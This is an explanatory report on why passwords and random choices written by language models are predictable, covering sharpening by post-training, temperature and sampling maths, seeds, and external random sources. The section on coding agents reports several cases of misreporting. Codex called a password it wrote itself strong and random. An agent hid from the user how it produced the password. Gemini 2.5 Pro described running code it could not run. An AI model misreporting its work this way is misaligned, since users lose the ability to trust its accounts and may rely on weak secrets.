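$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

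where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the base model's probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. If all answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for each, and the bias simply raises every probability to the power $\gamma$ before rescaling. This has the same effect on whole answers as lowering the temperature.

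Over a whole password, a modest amount of sharpening can have a large effect. Suppose a base model writes 16 characters and at each step chooses between two candidates with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Its favorite password then has a probability of $0.7^{16}$, or 0.3%. If $\gamma = 3$, the favorite's probability at each step rises to

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 0.927,$$

and the probability of the whole password rises to about 30%. That is close to the 36% for Claude's most common string, although real passwords involve more than two candidates per step and nobody has measured $\gamma$ for Claude.

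But sharpening alone can't explain Ansari's results. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the base model's most likely number should stay the most likely, but it did in only 3 of the 15 pairs. Part of the mismatch could come from the different prompts, and in several base models the top number led only slightly. But the models also began to avoid round numbers, which suggests that post-training did more than exaggerate an existing skew.

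The formula does allow for such changes if the answers differ in reward. If $\beta = 0.1$, a reward 0.5 higher multiplies an answer's weight relative to the other by $e^5$, or about 150. If people comparing two passwords slightly preferred the one with more variety, or thought 17 was a better random number than 20, training could make the model choose the preferred answer almost every time. No published experiment has tested how people rate passwords in such comparisons.

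Jang and colleagues also note that these rewards usually score one answer at a time. A rater who sees a single good password can't tell that thousands of other users received the same one, so the reward doesn't penalize the repetition. Jang and colleagues propose scoring groups of answers together, or training models to match a distribution when a request calls for one, but they haven't tried either.

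Human preferences can't be the only cause, because learning from example answers also increased the skew in OLMo-2. Error also more than doubled in Mistral's tuned model, which Jang and colleagues note its developers describe as fine-tuned without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining, so it also rewards matching the frequencies in the data. A set of examples with only one reply to each request could teach the model to give that reply every time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. A model could start with too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data, and fine-tuning could move it toward the target in either case. This fits the view that the choice of training examples matters more than the method.

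### Larger models and the missing password test

These comparisons mostly involve small open models. Ansari's have at most 8 billion parameters, and the pairs that Jang and colleagues compared have 7 or 8 billion. West and Potts tested models with up to 70 billion and found that the larger ones chose single numbers less uniformly than the smaller ones, so making models larger doesn't seem to remove the skew.

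Outsiders can test only the finished versions of the leading commercial models. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven of these models to choose at random between equivalent options, 50 times for each question. On a scale where 1 means a uniform choice and 0 means always the same answer, the scores for questions in English text ranged from 0.78 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. An attacker who knew how the models tended to choose could pick an uninspected server at least 96.6% of the time, compared with 75% if the choice were uniform. The skew in these models is large, but without the base models for comparison, outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from post-training.

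Base models aren't reliable random generators either, so post-training made an existing problem worse. All three base models that Jang and colleagues tested did badly on both uneven five-way choices, and the base model of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored just over half the maximum distance in Ansari's test. West and Potts found that Llama's base models already chose 7 more often than any other number.

No published study seems to have asked base models for random passwords and compared the results with those from the tuned versions. The nearest work is *PassGPT+* (2026), which fine-tunes GPT-2, an early base model, on passwords that people chose. It reports that what GPT-2 had learned from ordinary text, such as which characters tend to occur together, already captured much of the structure of those passwords. This supports the idea that a base model can learn human password habits from text. But *PassGPT+*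 fine-tuned the model to imitate human passwords, so it can't show what a base model would write after text introducing a strong random password.

It is hard to predict how strong a base model's passwords would be. If the model lost as little entropy on each character as OLMo3 did on a digit, its 16-character passwords would have about 96 of the possible 98 bits. But they would probably be much weaker if the imitation argument is right, because many examples in the training text came from people trying to look random.

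OLMo-2 would be a good model for the missing test. A researcher could give each of its four released stages the same text to continue, such as the start of a page of randomly generated passwords, and calculate the entropy at each step over a few dozen replies. Collecting several hundred passwords per stage would also show when the alternation and the lack of repeats appear. If the base model already alternated types as strictly as Claude, pretraining would be the main source of that pattern. If the pattern appeared only after fine-tuning, Irregular's explanation would be hard to defend.

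Four-digit PINs would be a useful intermediate case, since they are real secrets but have only 10,000 possible values. It would be surprising if models chose them almost uniformly, because in Ansari's test with numbers up to 100, the median tuned model had a distance of 0.84 from uniform. Showing that they did would also require far more than the 50 or 100 requests common in this field. A model that used only 1,000 of the 10,000 PINs, each equally often, would still produce 50 different ones in 50 requests about 29% of the time.

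Even 200 requests would not be enough to establish that a model's choice of PINs is close to uniform. A uniform choice would produce about 2 matching pairs on average, and a model that never used half of the PINs would produce about 4, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 requests, the averages would be about 50 and 100, which are easy to tell apart. A small sample could still rule out an extreme preference, such as a 7 in first place 97% of the time.

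## Testing whether temperature helps

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities before each draw, which makes each character harder to predict. But where a model strongly favors one character, a small increase helps little, and a large one can make the model write things that aren't passwords. Anthropic's newest models don't accept higher temperatures.

### How temperature changes entropy

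If one token is $r$ times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is $r^{1/T}$ times as likely at temperature $T$. A ratio of 100 therefore becomes 10 at $T = 2$ and about 2.5 at $T = 5$. The ratio approaches 1 as $T$ rises, but no temperature can make unequal probabilities exactly equal.

For a single draw, the entropy in natural units is

$$H = \ln Z - \frac{E[z]}{T}, \qquad Z = \sum_i \exp(z_i/T),$$

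where $E[z]$ is the average logit, weighted by the probabilities at temperature $T$. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{T^3},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the logits under the same probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so more heat never lowers the entropy of a draw, and it raises it whenever the logits differ. But if one token has nearly all the probability, almost every draw has the same logit, the variance is close to zero, and a little extra heat does almost nothing.

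One character in the GPT-5.2 password that Irregular analyzed had a reported probability of 99.7%. If the other 69 characters of the 70-character set share the remaining 0.3% equally, this character is about 23,000 times as likely as any other, a gap of 10 logits, and the draw has an entropy of 0.05 bits. At $T = 2$ the ratio falls to 151, the character's probability falls to 69%, and the entropy rises to 2.8 bits. At $T = 5$ its probability is just under 10%, and the entropy is 6.0 bits, close to the 6.13 bits of a uniform pick. Entropy rises fastest near $T = 2$, at about 3.9 bits per unit of temperature, compared with 0.4 at $T = 1$.

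Min-entropy rises more slowly and is still only 0.54 bits for this character at $T = 2$. A password of 16 such characters would have about 45 bits of Shannon entropy, but the most likely password would come up about once in 400 requests.

The formula applies to one draw at a time, and raising the temperature can in principle lower the entropy of a whole password. Suppose that at $T = 1$ the first character is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After an A, 16 symbols are equally likely (4 bits), and after a B the next character is always 7. The total entropy is $0.47 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.07$ bits. At $T = 2$ the probability of A drops to 0.75, and the total falls to $0.81 + 0.75 \times 4 = 3.81$ bits, because the model picks B more often and the character after B is fixed. This example is contrived, and real passwords probably do gain entropy when the temperature rises.

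### When the output stops being a password

So far the calculation assumes that only the 70 characters can come next. A real model gives some probability to every token in its vocabulary, including words, bits of code and characters from other scripts. Suppose there are 200,000 of these unrelated tokens, each with a logit 20 below the favorite's. At $T = 1$ each is about 500 million times less likely than the favorite, and all of them together have 0.04% of the probability. At $T = 2$ each is only 22,000 times less likely. If the favorite has weight 1, the other 69 characters have a combined weight of 0.46, and the unrelated tokens take

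$$\frac{200{,}000 \times e^{-10}}{1 + 0.46 + 200{,}000 \times e^{-10}} \approx \frac{9.08}{10.54} \approx 86\%.$$

| Temperature | Entropy of the choice among the 70 characters | Share of unrelated tokens | Chance that 16 tokens in a row are password characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 bits | 0.04% | 99.3% |
| 1.3 | 0.37 bits | 3.9% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.88 bits | 23% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.8 bits | 86% | 1 in 57 trillion |
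| 5 | 6.0 bits | 99.7% | 1 in $10^{41}$ |

(The last column assumes the same probabilities at every step. A real model would probably do worse, because after one stray word it would be continuing a text that no longer looks like a password.)

In this example, no temperature gives a strong password. A 16-character password needs 5 bits per character to reach 80 bits, which requires a temperature just under 3. But at $T = 3$, the unrelated tokens have almost 99% of the probability.

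The result is sensitive to the gap of 20 logits, which is an invented figure. With a gap of 30, the unrelated tokens would take only 4% of the probability at $T = 2$, and about half of all 16-token strings would contain none of them. Keeping the unrelated tokens' share down to 1% at $T = 3$ would require a gap of about 47. Whether any range of temperatures is usable therefore depends on the model, and the only way to find out is to look at its logits or try it.

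Truncation can remove the tail, but the usual settings don't suit passwords. Top-k with $k = 70$ would keep only the 70 characters in the example, where they happen to be the 70 most likely tokens. But in a real model, a space or a quotation mark may well rank above an unpopular digit. The more common $k = 20$ would limit each draw to 20 tokens, or 4.3 bits at most. Top-p does little because samplers typically apply it after the temperature. At $T = 2$, a top-p of 0.95 would keep about 188,000 of the 200,000 unrelated tokens.

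### Irregular's tests at 0 and 1

Irregular repeated its password request to Claude Opus 4.6 ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 1, the lowest and highest settings Claude then accepted. At 0, all ten answers were `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, which was also the most common answer at 0.7. At 1, that string came up twice, and the other eight answers were all different.

Small samples tend to contain a larger share of different strings, so chance could easily explain why nine out of ten passwords were different, compared with 30 out of 50 at temperature 0.7. Ten passwords picked at random from the list of 50 would include 7.3 different ones on average, and would include nine or more a little under one time in five.

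The passwords had hardly changed. Four of the ten, including one that occurs twice, were already among the 30 different strings collected at 0.7, so an attacker who tried that list would have guessed all four. Another, `k7#Tm9$vLp2&xQ!8`, matches an earlier password except for the order of its last two characters. Five of the ten start with G, and eight have a 7 in second place. No password contains the same character twice or has two neighboring characters of the same type, and all ten use only characters that occur in the earlier list.

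Ten samples are too few to measure how much the higher temperature helped. The favorite password appeared in two of them, a share of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. If its true share were still 36%, it would appear two or fewer times in ten samples 24% of the time.

A rough model suggests that the share did fall. It assumes that the most likely character has one alternative at each of the 16 steps, with the same odds every time. A 36% share at a temperature of 0.7 then means odds of about 15 to 1 per character. At a temperature of 1, the odds fall to 6.7 to 1 and the whole string's share to 11%. Irregular's ten passwords are consistent with either figure. Another 50 requests would probably have distinguished the two shares.

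Irregular concludes that adjusting the temperature can't make these passwords strong. This is very likely right for Claude, whose maximum temperature is 1, since even a share of 11% would be terrible. But the test covers only one model and one prompt, and it can't show what happens at a temperature of 2 in models that allow it.

Testing at a temperature of 0 is more useful to an attacker than to a defender. If a model accepts that setting, a single request will probably reveal the password it generates most often. Ten identical answers out of ten show, with 95% confidence, only that the model gives that answer more than about 74% of the time, so other answers are still possible. Anthropic warned in its 2025 documentation that results at a temperature of 0 are not fully deterministic, and Irregular reports that closed models typically keep some randomness at that setting.

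Rounding is one possible reason. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari compared greedy decoding on two computers with different number formats, and the results matched in 117 of 125 cases. The exceptions occur when the two leading candidates are almost tied, so a rounding difference can change which one is chosen.

### Experiments with random numbers

No published study seems to have measured passwords at temperatures above 1, so the best evidence comes from simpler random choices. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, or for a number from a normal distribution (the bell curve), at seven temperatures from 0 to 2. They changed one setting at a time and left the others at their recommended values.

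For each setting they calculated a p-value, the probability that a source with the right distribution would produce results at least this far off. For digits, the p-value stayed close to zero at every temperature. For the normal distribution, the highest was 0.00000007, at a temperature of 1.8. Qwen3-8B still produced 5 and 7 more often than other digits at a temperature of 2, as it had at 0.2.

The results moved closer to the target as the temperature rose, so Gu and colleagues also tried temperatures of 2.5, 3, 4, 5 and 10. The tests still rejected the hypothesis that the numbers followed the target distribution. The models also often failed to put the number in a box as instructed, and they gave enormous numbers more often.

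This breakdown probably wasn't caused by a long tail of unrelated tokens, assuming that top-k stayed at 20, the recommended value for Qwen3. Even the 20 most likely tokens include many that would be wrong in an ordinary sentence or a formatting command. At a temperature of 10, a gap of 10 logits means odds of only 2.7 to 1, so the model will often pick a wrong token. These models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and may have chosen a number by the end of it. Raising the temperature only for the final answer then makes little difference, but raising it earlier garbles the reasoning.

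The p-values show that temperature didn't make the choice uniform, but they are a poor measure of how much it helped. With about 1,000 samples, a model that gave one digit a probability of 14% and every other digit 9.6% would usually fail the test. Its entropy would be only 0.01 bits short of the maximum, which wouldn't matter for a password. The entropy at each temperature would be more informative.

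Jang and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and worked out how much heat GPT-4o would need. In their 70/30 choice between A and B, the two logits were more than 14 apart. To turn a gap of 14 into odds of 7 to 3, the temperature must be

$$T = \frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17.$$

The API's maximum was 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1 in favor of A.

A single temperature also can't suit every request. In a task with five answers, the top two should have had probabilities of 40% and 30%, but the gap between them was over 16. Jang and colleagues calculate that correcting the odds between them would take a temperature of about 56. For a three-way choice with targets of 50%, 30% and 20%, the gap was 3.75, so the same formula gives a temperature of about 7. Even these temperatures correct only the odds between the top two answers, and the rest may still be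 wrong.

Jang and colleagues tested temperature using opinion surveys, in which GPT-4o played respondents with different backgrounds. As the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.5, the average distance between its answers and those of real people fell from 0.490 to 0.463. On a partly different set of questions, they asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the entropy of the answers from 0.21 to 0.31 bits, whereas five equally likely answers would have 2.32 bits. Survey answers shouldn't be uniform, so these figures can't be applied directly to passwords, but they fit the prediction that a small rise in temperature adds little entropy to a very lopsided choice.

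Ansari could test many more settings because the study needed no sampling. It covered 29 combinations: seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2, each with four truncation settings, plus greedy decoding. For random numbers from 1 to 30 at a temperature of 1, top-p truncation at 0.95 adds at most 0.082 to the distance from a uniform distribution. Many tuned models are more than 0.9 from uniform even without truncation, so turning it off would hardly help them.

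Temperature had a larger effect in at least one case. Without truncation, the smallest Qwen3 model's most likely number had a probability of 0.579 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.358 at a temperature of 1. Truncation also reduced randomness more at 0.7, where it raised that number's probability to 0.799 on one computer and left only 5 of the 30 numbers possible.

The 29 settings include a temperature of 2, but the paper doesn't report how far the answers were from uniform at that temperature. Its only figures for it compare the two computers, on which the most likely number was the same in 96.1% of cases.

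The most extreme model, the tuned gemma-3-4b, gives 17 a probability of 0.9996. By a rough estimate, it would still answer 17 about 90% of the time at a temperature of 2. This assumes that the other 29 numbers share the remaining probability equally and that each number is a single token. The entropy would be 0.9 bits out of a possible 4.9, and the distance from uniform would fall only from 0.966 to 0.87.

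### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

People generally can't set the temperature in a chatbot's app. Programmers using the API often could, but Anthropic has now largely removed the option. Its 2025 documentation gave a range of 0 to 1, with 1 as the default. Anthropic says that requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which came after the model in Irregular's study, return an error if they set any temperature other than the default.

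The same applies to newer models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values cause an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists the limits for a slightly older model on Bedrock, the service Irregular used. Temperature must be 1 or unset, top-p must be at least 0.99 if set, and top-k isn't available.

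Some older models still let users change the temperature. Anthropic's *Release notes* from late 2026 mention that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the company's watermark if the request sets a non-default temperature, which implies that the model still accepts such requests.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the API accepts temperature, top-p and requests for log-probabilities with GPT-5.2 only when the reasoning effort is "none", which is the default. Requests that include any of these fail at other effort levels, and they always fail with older models such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

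Because of these restrictions, nobody can repeat Irregular's tests at temperature 0 or 0.7 on current Claude models, so new samples will only show passwords at the default setting. An attacker can no longer find a model's most likely password with one request at temperature 0, but can still find it by asking a few dozen times. Users lose very little, since Claude never let them set the temperature above the default.

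### Masking and flattening an open model

Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no such limits and can change the probabilities directly. The first step is to mask the vocabulary. Before each character is chosen, the software sets the logit of every token to minus infinity, except for the 70 tokens that consist of one allowed character. The masked tokens then have a probability of exactly zero at any temperature, so they can't crowd out the allowed characters when the temperature is high. The mask also blocks the token that ends a reply, so the software has to stop the model after 16 characters.

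Masking alone doesn't make the password strong. In the example with the 99.7% favorite, it leaves the entropy at 0.05 bits. Ansari recommends a similar remedy for random numbers, rescaling the probabilities over the valid answers and sampling from the result. As stated, this can't work either, because rescaling removes answers that aren't numbers but doesn't change gemma-3-4b's preference for 17.

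The second step is therefore to flatten what is left. With the mask in place, the temperature can go as high as one likes. Suppose the logits of the 70 characters are never more than 20 apart. At a temperature of 100, the favorite is at most $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ times as likely as any other character, so its probability is at most

$$\frac{1.22}{1.22 + 69} \approx 0.0174.$$

That is a min-entropy of at least 5.85 bits per character, or 93.5 bits for a 16-character password, compared with 98 bits for a uniformly random one. Such a password is strong, and the bound holds whatever the earlier characters were. The temperature should return to normal for the rest of the reply. This is easy for someone who controls the sampler, but the APIs apply one setting to everything the model writes.

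Giving all 70 characters the same logit is simpler still, and makes the password exactly uniform. But the software then discards the billions of values the model computes, so a different model, or one with random parameters, would produce passwords of the same quality. This is already almost true at a temperature of 100. The sampler alone generates the password, using a random number to pick one of 70 equal segments for each character, which Python's *secrets* module can do in one line of code.

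Flattening the distribution also makes the password's security depend on the sampler's random numbers. An attacker can guess "v" for GPT-5.2's first character without knowing the random number, but with 70 equal segments that number completely determines the character. Software for running language models often uses an ordinary pseudorandom generator, which is fast and lets developers reproduce results. An attacker who can work out the generator's state can predict a password even if it looks perfectly uniform, so the sampler would need a CSPRNG as well.

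## Testing prompts, seeds and outside random generators

Most people can't change a model's sampler, but they can reword the request, have the model write a random string and compute a choice from it, give the model a random number, or tell it to run a password generator. These remedies bring in progressively more randomness from outside the model, which mostly determines how well they work.

### Rewording the request

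Irregular concludes that no prompt can make model-written passwords strong. Its three main lists all come from one plain request, however, so this conclusion rests on its general argument about prediction and not on a comparison of prompts. Jang and colleagues did compare prompts, using simpler choices. They gave GPT-4o five target distributions and tried eight ways of asking for a single draw, with 200 calls for each target. They also tried two ways of asking the model to describe the distribution:

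| Request | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| Feedback on earlier answers | 0.47 |
| Apologetic wording | 0.48 |
| Third-person wording | 0.50 |
| Naming the model's bias | 0.52 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| A sampling algorithm to follow | 0.48 |
| A list of many draws in one reply | 0.03 |
| The probabilities themselves | 0.03 |

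A model that always gave the most likely answer would score about 0.54 on these targets, so even the best of the eight prompts reduced the error by only a fifth.

The sampling algorithm depends on a random number that the model has to make up. To answer A 70% of the time, the model picks a number between 0 and 1 and answers A if the number is below 0.7. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for such a number, the numbers it gave clustered around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for uniform numbers. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about 91% of them are below 0.7, so the model answers A far too often even if it follows the other steps correctly.

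Forbidding the model's most common answer doesn't help much either. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. That raises the min-entropy from 0.36 bits to 0.94, out of a possible 6.6. A user who forbids `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` should expect a similar result, and an attacker can send the model the same prompt to find the new most common password.

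Prompting alone can't turn the good results in the last two rows of the table into a password. A model can correctly output a probability of 1/70 for each of 70 characters, but something still has to pick characters at random using those probabilities, and if a program does that, the program is the password generator.

### Seeds that the model writes itself

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) proposes a prompt that does improve simple choices. The model first writes a random string, then computes its answer from that string using a method it chooses. It often adds up the character codes (the numbers computers use for characters, such as 71 for G) and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of options. Another method is a rolling hash, which multiplies each code by a different power of some base before adding, so the order of the characters also matters.

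Suppose a model has to toss a coin and uses the password Claude generates most often as its seed. The codes of its 16 characters add up to 1,119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2. If 0 means heads and 1 means tails, the answer is tails.

The method works because a preference for certain characters need not lead to a preference for tails. Misaki and Akiba tested it on a coin that should land heads 30% of the time, in ten sets of 100 tosses. Without the method, GPT-4o got exactly the score it would get by answering tails every time. With the method, its error was equivalent to being off by about 13 percentage points. The equivalent figure for an ordinary pseudorandom generator was about 6 points, since its results also vary by chance over 100 tosses. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the generator.

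These are real improvements, but they don't carry over to passwords. If $X$ is the seed and $f$ is a fixed calculation, then

$$H(f(X)) \le H(X).$$

The seed determines the result, so knowing both involves no more uncertainty than knowing the seed alone. By the chain rule,

$$H(X) = H(X, f(X)) = H(f(X)) + H(X \mid f(X)),$$

and the last term can't be negative. Calculation can spread the available entropy more evenly over a few outcomes, but can't create any. The same limit holds for min-entropy, since the result computed from the likeliest seed is at least as likely as that seed.

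A coin toss needs only one bit, so it can tolerate a poor seed. Suppose one seed appears 36% of the time, like Claude's favorite password, and the other seeds split evenly between heads and tails. The favored side then comes up with probability

$$0.36 + \frac{0.64}{2} = 0.68.$$

In Irregular's list of 50 Claude passwords, the character codes add up to an odd number for 34 passwords (68%) and an even number for 16 (32%). Using odd or even as a coin flip gives 0.90 bits of entropy, which is enough for many games, but a strong password needs about 100 bits. If the model used the listed passwords as seeds and calculated new passwords from them, one new password would still come up at least 36% of the time, however complicated the calculation.

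Seeds written for this purpose look a lot like model-written passwords. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its seeds with `K7mP9xQ2`. Irregular found a similar opening, `K7#mP9`, in passwords from older Claude models. Removing the `#` leaves the first five characters of `K7mP9xQ2`.

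Guo and colleagues also asked six models for 1,000 random 16-character strings each, drawn from the 95 printable characters. All six failed a test of whether they chose characters uniformly. Claude Opus 4.6 used only 68 of the 95 characters, and Kimi-K2.5 only 29. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94 but failed because it used some much more often than others.

Their own method has the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them position by position. Each comparison gives a 1 if the first string's character has the higher code and a 0 otherwise. If both characters come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the higher code, even if the model strongly prefers certain characters. The only bias then comes from ties, which count as 0 and so make 0 more likely than 1.

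For numbers that should be uniform between 0 and 1, this helped Claude Opus 4.6 considerably. Guo and colleagues measured the largest gap between the share of answers below any given point and the share that should be there. The gap was 0.72 when Claude simply named a number, 0.24 with one seed and 0.14 with two. It would exceed 0.096 only about 5% of the time for 200 truly random numbers, so Claude's numbers were still not uniform. (The single-seed method also made some cases worse, though Misaki and Akiba designed it for choices between a few options.)

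Even if the two strings were perfectly random, 16 comparisons would yield at most 16 bits, so a password computed from them could take at most 65,536 values, whatever its length. Guo and colleagues warn against using their method for cryptographic keys or other secrets, since someone who knows the prompt may be able to predict the seeds.

### Could long reasoning gather enough randomness?

The limit applies to everything the model draws at random, not just a 16-character seed. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If 10,000 tokens had an average entropy of 0.1 bits each, they would total 1,000 bits, ten times what a strong password needs. A suitable calculation might concentrate enough of that entropy into 16 characters.

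Misaki and Akiba prove a result of this kind, assuming that every character in the alphabet always has at least some minimum probability, whatever came before. With 70 characters and a minimum of 0.001, no character can have a probability above 0.931, which is close to the average of 0.94 per character for Claude's favorite password. By their formula, each character then contributes at least 0.2 bits. About 475 characters would contain 98 bits, and about 700 would leave a reasonable safety margin for turning them into a nearly uniform password, so a biased model could in principle write a strong password.

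The assumption is hard to meet, though. Top-k and top-p truncation set the probabilities of many tokens to zero, and the proof then provides no guarantee. Claude's passwords don't appear to meet it either, since all 26 that start with G continue with the same seven characters.

The randomness also has to affect the answer. A model can phrase its reasoning in countless ways and still pick 7 every time. The reasoning models that Gu and colleagues tested similarly kept favoring the same digits. To avoid this, the model would have to run a proper calculation on the whole string, using numbers of about 30 decimal digits. In another experiment by Gu and colleagues, models lost accuracy when they had to multiply two large numbers in text.

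Misaki and Akiba found evidence that more reasoning helps. They had the model s1.1-32B choose integers from 0 to 127 and controlled how long it reasoned. The choices were much closer to uniform with a budget of 30,000 tokens than with 512. But even a perfectly uniform choice from 128 integers has only 7 bits of entropy.

They also had the model write strings at a temperature of 0 and found that longer reasoning made the strings more complex and harder to compress. At that temperature the model makes no random draws, so anyone who uses the same prompt and settings should usually get the same strings. Their entropy, in the sense that matters for passwords, is therefore close to zero. They describe the strings as high-entropy, but complexity measures how irregular a string looks, and an attacker can guess even a very irregular string by reproducing it.

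Long reasoning might therefore produce a good password, but nobody seems to have shown that it does. Showing it would require adding up the model's probabilities over many long replies, because different reasoning can lead to the same password. Even a successful method would use thousands of tokens to do what a computer's own random generator does in well under a second.

### Random numbers from outside

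A user can also put a random number in the prompt. Gu and colleagues gave models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to use it to choose from a list. In one example, the number was about 0.6394 and the list had seven colors. The model multiplied the number by seven to get about 4.48, dropped the fraction to get 4, and counted from zero to reach purple, the fifth color.

The four largest Qwen3 models in the test, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, converted the supplied numbers into digits and passed the test for uniformity. All four had the same p-value, 0.23, which suggests that they made the same conversions. Their success confirms that the models have difficulty producing randomness, not using it.

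The result can't contain more randomness than the supplied number. A typical computer-generated decimal between 0 and 1 has at most 53 random bits, which isn't enough for a 98-bit password, and it may have far fewer. The two numbers in Gu and colleagues' printed examples, 0.6394267984578837 and 0.025010755222666936, are the first two that Python's ordinary generator produces from the seed 42. A fixed seed is sensible in an experiment that others should be able to repeat, but it would make a password easy to guess. Someone who does have 98 unpredictable bits doesn't need the model, because a short program can turn them into characters without making arithmetic mistakes or sending them to a chatbot.

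Gu and colleagues also had models carry out the steps of a pseudorandom generator in text, without running any code. The prompt contained a seed and a short program that updates a number called the state:

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1103515245 \times s + 12345) \bmod 2^{31}.$$

The program picks a digit by taking the remainder after dividing the new state by 10. Qwen3-8B gave the correct digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, but the small Qwen3-1.7B was correct only 21.3% of the time.

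This generator is insecure even when it is computed accurately. Its state has only 31 bits, so there are at most about 2.1 billion possible passwords, however long they are. An attacker who knows the program could try every starting state in about 0.2 seconds at 10 billion guesses per second. The multiplier and the added constant are also both odd, so the state alternates between odd and even, and so does the output. From a seed of 0, the first six digits are 5, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 8. With a set of 70 characters, an attacker who knows one character can rule out half the candidates for the next, and after about six characters can usually work out the rest.

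A model that could do many more steps without error might be able to run a real cryptographic generator, but it would still need a secret, unpredictable seed. When Gu and colleagues told models to choose their own seeds, the models favored certain seeds, as they had favored certain digits.

### What coding agents do

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer, so it can call a secure generator directly. Whether it does so is another matter. Irregular asked several agents for passwords in early 2026 and found that the choice could depend on a single word:

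| Agent and model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | Usually wrote the password itself, sometimes ran a secure generator |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Usually ran a secure generator for "generate" but wrote the password itself for "suggest" |
| Gemini CLI, mainly Gemini 3 Flash | Same pattern as Claude Code with Opus 4.6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | Sometimes ran a secure generator, sometimes wrote the password itself |

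Codex did this even at its highest reasoning setting, describing a password it had written itself as strong and random. In one run, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 reasoned that such a simple request needed no tools, but left this out of its answer. In another, an agent using GPT-5.2-Codex planned to check with the user, then asked only about length and character types, which didn't tell the user how it would make the password.

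During larger tasks, users may not know that the agent is creating a password. Irregular found that some agents often used a secure generator when asked to "set up a secure MariaDB server" (MariaDB is a database program), but might write the password themselves when asked to set up a MariaDB server and then configure a root user. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, also wrote its own password when it registered an account on the discussion site Hacker News.

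The problem affects other secrets too. One agent wrote a web service with the access key `sk-metrics-4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d`, which the service uses unless the person running it sets another. The last 24 characters are hexadecimal, a notation that uses ten digits and six letters, and they alternate between digits and letters. About one in 18 million random keys would do this.

Irregular says what the agents "usually" or "sometimes" did but gives no counts, so its tests show that both behaviors occur, but not how often. The tests also predate newer models. Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Code on November 9, well after Irregular's study, according to the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026). Current agents may well choose the secure method more often, as Opus 4.6 did compared with Opus 4.5, but it would be unwise to assume so, because nobody seems to have published a repeat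 of the tests with them.

Since February, the password manager 1Password has added a feature that lets AI agents log in without seeing the user's passwords (Ofonagoro, 2026, *1Password Lets AI Agents Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords*). The feature addresses the objection that an attacker could trick an agent into revealing a password it has seen. It does not make a weak password stronger, so the password manager should generate the password as well as store it.

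### When the agent runs the wrong code

An agent that runs code to generate passwords can still produce weak ones if the code uses the wrong random generator. In *How to Build a Secure Password Generator with Python*, Qaiser (2026) recalls making this mistake by building a password generator with Python's default generator, the `random` module, which isn't meant for secrets.

Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to pick a random digit. The models used Python's `random` module and the code looked fine, but the picks were still heavily skewed. The researchers suspect that the environment running the code started from the same seed every time. Results improved when they told the models to use the current time as the seed, although Gemini 2.5 didn't always do so.

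That fix is good enough for a simulation but not for a password, because an attacker may know roughly when someone created an account. If the program reads the time to the nearest microsecond, there are 86.4 billion possible seeds for a given day, and trying them all would take less than 9 seconds at 10 billion guesses per second. The `secrets` module avoids this weakness because it gets its random numbers from the operating system, so seeding `random` doesn't affect it.

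An agent may also claim to have run code when it hasn't. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro had no tool for running code, but its reasoning summary described running a Python script and pasting in the output. The 1,024 digits it was supposed to produce soon settled into repeating cycles of ten.

### A sound procedure

For a website account, the simplest solution is the generator in a password manager. For a server or a program, this command produces a strong password on most Linux and Mac computers:

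```
head -c 12 /dev/random | base64
```

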